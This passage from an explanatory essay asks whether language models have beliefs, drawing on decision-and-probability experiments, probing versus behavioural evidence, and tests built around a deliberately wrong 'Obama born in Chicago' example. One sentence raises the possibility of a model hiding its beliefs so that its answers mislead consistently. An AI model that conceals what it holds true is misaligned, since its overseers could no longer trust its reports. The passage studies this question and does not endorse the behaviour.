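Smolin and Wilder inferred z, the hidden number for each case, from a model's answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the model's decisions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%, and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the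 best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers gave together.

Some of the decisions were the same problem worded differently. If an event has probability p, a bet that wins 2 points if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. Telling the model to act above a probability of one third, or that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, should produce the same choice. Weaker models often acted only at a higher degree of belief when the question was framed as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this difference.

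Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that they show belief. A simple program that calculated each patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold set by the user would fit their equation perfectly. This comparison is less damaging because, for the most capable models, the equation still predicted decisions well when the researchers fitted it on two of the three domains and two of the three framings, then tested it on the remaining domain and framing. But the prompt contained most of the evidence in these cases, so the experiments give little indication of whether a model believes a fact it has stored.

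It is also unclear what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Copies of a model with identical weights can therefore come to different beliefs in different conversations.

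### Whether internal evidence is enough

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they consider its behaviour poor evidence of what it believes. Economists can find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by letting them choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read and edit every number in its hidden states, which they can't do with a brain.

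In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Someone accepts a claim by treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent, without believing it. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says, has to be fairly coherent, and can concern any subject, so it could satisfy much the same criteria as belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe a model in many settings to tell the two apart.

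They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings through electric fields, and researchers had studied them using signals that covered the whole fish. The researchers realised that prey produce narrow signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

This objection is strong against a probe tested on only one kind of prompt, but weaker against internal methods in general, because researchers could record the same probe's output while varying the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute. They also describe models that search the web, write code and send e-mail. These abilities make behaviour a richer source of evidence than it was when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote.

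Both sides connect belief to behaviour. The criterion of use requires an effect on behaviour, and Yamin and colleagues describe their tests as a way of applying it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that almost every theory of belief requires some disposition to act. They think language models do represent the world internally, but find the evidence on action inconclusive. If they are right, internal evidence can't establish belief without behavioural evidence. The two sides still disagree about whether behaviour is enough on its own. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson say it is, because they think having a belief is just behaving in ways that the belief best explains. Representationalists also require an internal state. Their position has a practical advantage when a model may be hiding its beliefs, since its answers and decisions could then be consistently misleading.

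### Testing the belief that Obama was born in Chicago

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The table lists what researchers would have to observe before saying that the model believes Obama was born in Chicago.

| Test | What the researchers do | Result that would support a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (internal) | Take a probe that is accurate on facts the model reliably gets right, and apply it to "Obama was born in Chicago" | The probe scores the statement as true |
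| Coherence (internal) | Apply the probe to related statements | "Obama was born in Illinois" scores as true; "Obama was not born in Chicago" and "Obama was born in Honolulu" score as false |
| Uniformity (internal) | Train the probe without using any birthplaces | The scores stay the same |
| Use (internal) | Push the hidden states for the statement toward falsity | Answers that depend on his birthplace change, but the model still answers that he taught law in Chicago |
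| Decisions (behavioural) | Ask for a probability, then offer bets in separate conversations | The model accepts the bets that its stated probability makes worthwhile |
| Consequences (behavioural) | Ask which US presidents were born in Illinois | The model lists Obama as well as Ronald Reagan |
| Settings (behavioural) | Change the task and raise the stakes | The model keeps to Chicago |
| Evidence (behavioural) | Supply a copy of Obama's birth certificate from Hawaii | The model gives Chicago a lower probability |

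The test of consequences is the best guard against mistaking a loose association for a belief. If the model answers "Chicago" only when the prompt asks for a city, and otherwise treats Obama as a president from Hawaii, the association between the two names has produced a wrong answer but probably doesn't amount to a belief. Researchers should ask each question in a separate conversation, since once "Chicago" is in the text, a model may stay consistent with it simply because consistent text is more probable.

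The same tests would give a different result for Brenda Johnston's birthplace. Even if the model replied "Portland" every time, it might give Portland a probability of only 4%, in which case it should refuse an even bet on that answer. At most, it believes that she was born in some American city.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) found that models take back a wrong answer only if an internal signal marks it as incorrect while they are generating it. Steering this signal changed whether they took the answer back. The signal, which Yang calls the model's belief, often disagreed with the model's answers to direct factual questions. A model could therefore answer "Honolulu" when asked where Obama was born, yet write in a biography that he was born in Chicago and leave the error uncorrected. It would then do badly on coherence, and no single degree of belief would predict all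 its answers. Researchers could say that it has no settled belief about his birthplace, or that it believes one thing when answering the question and another when writing the biography.
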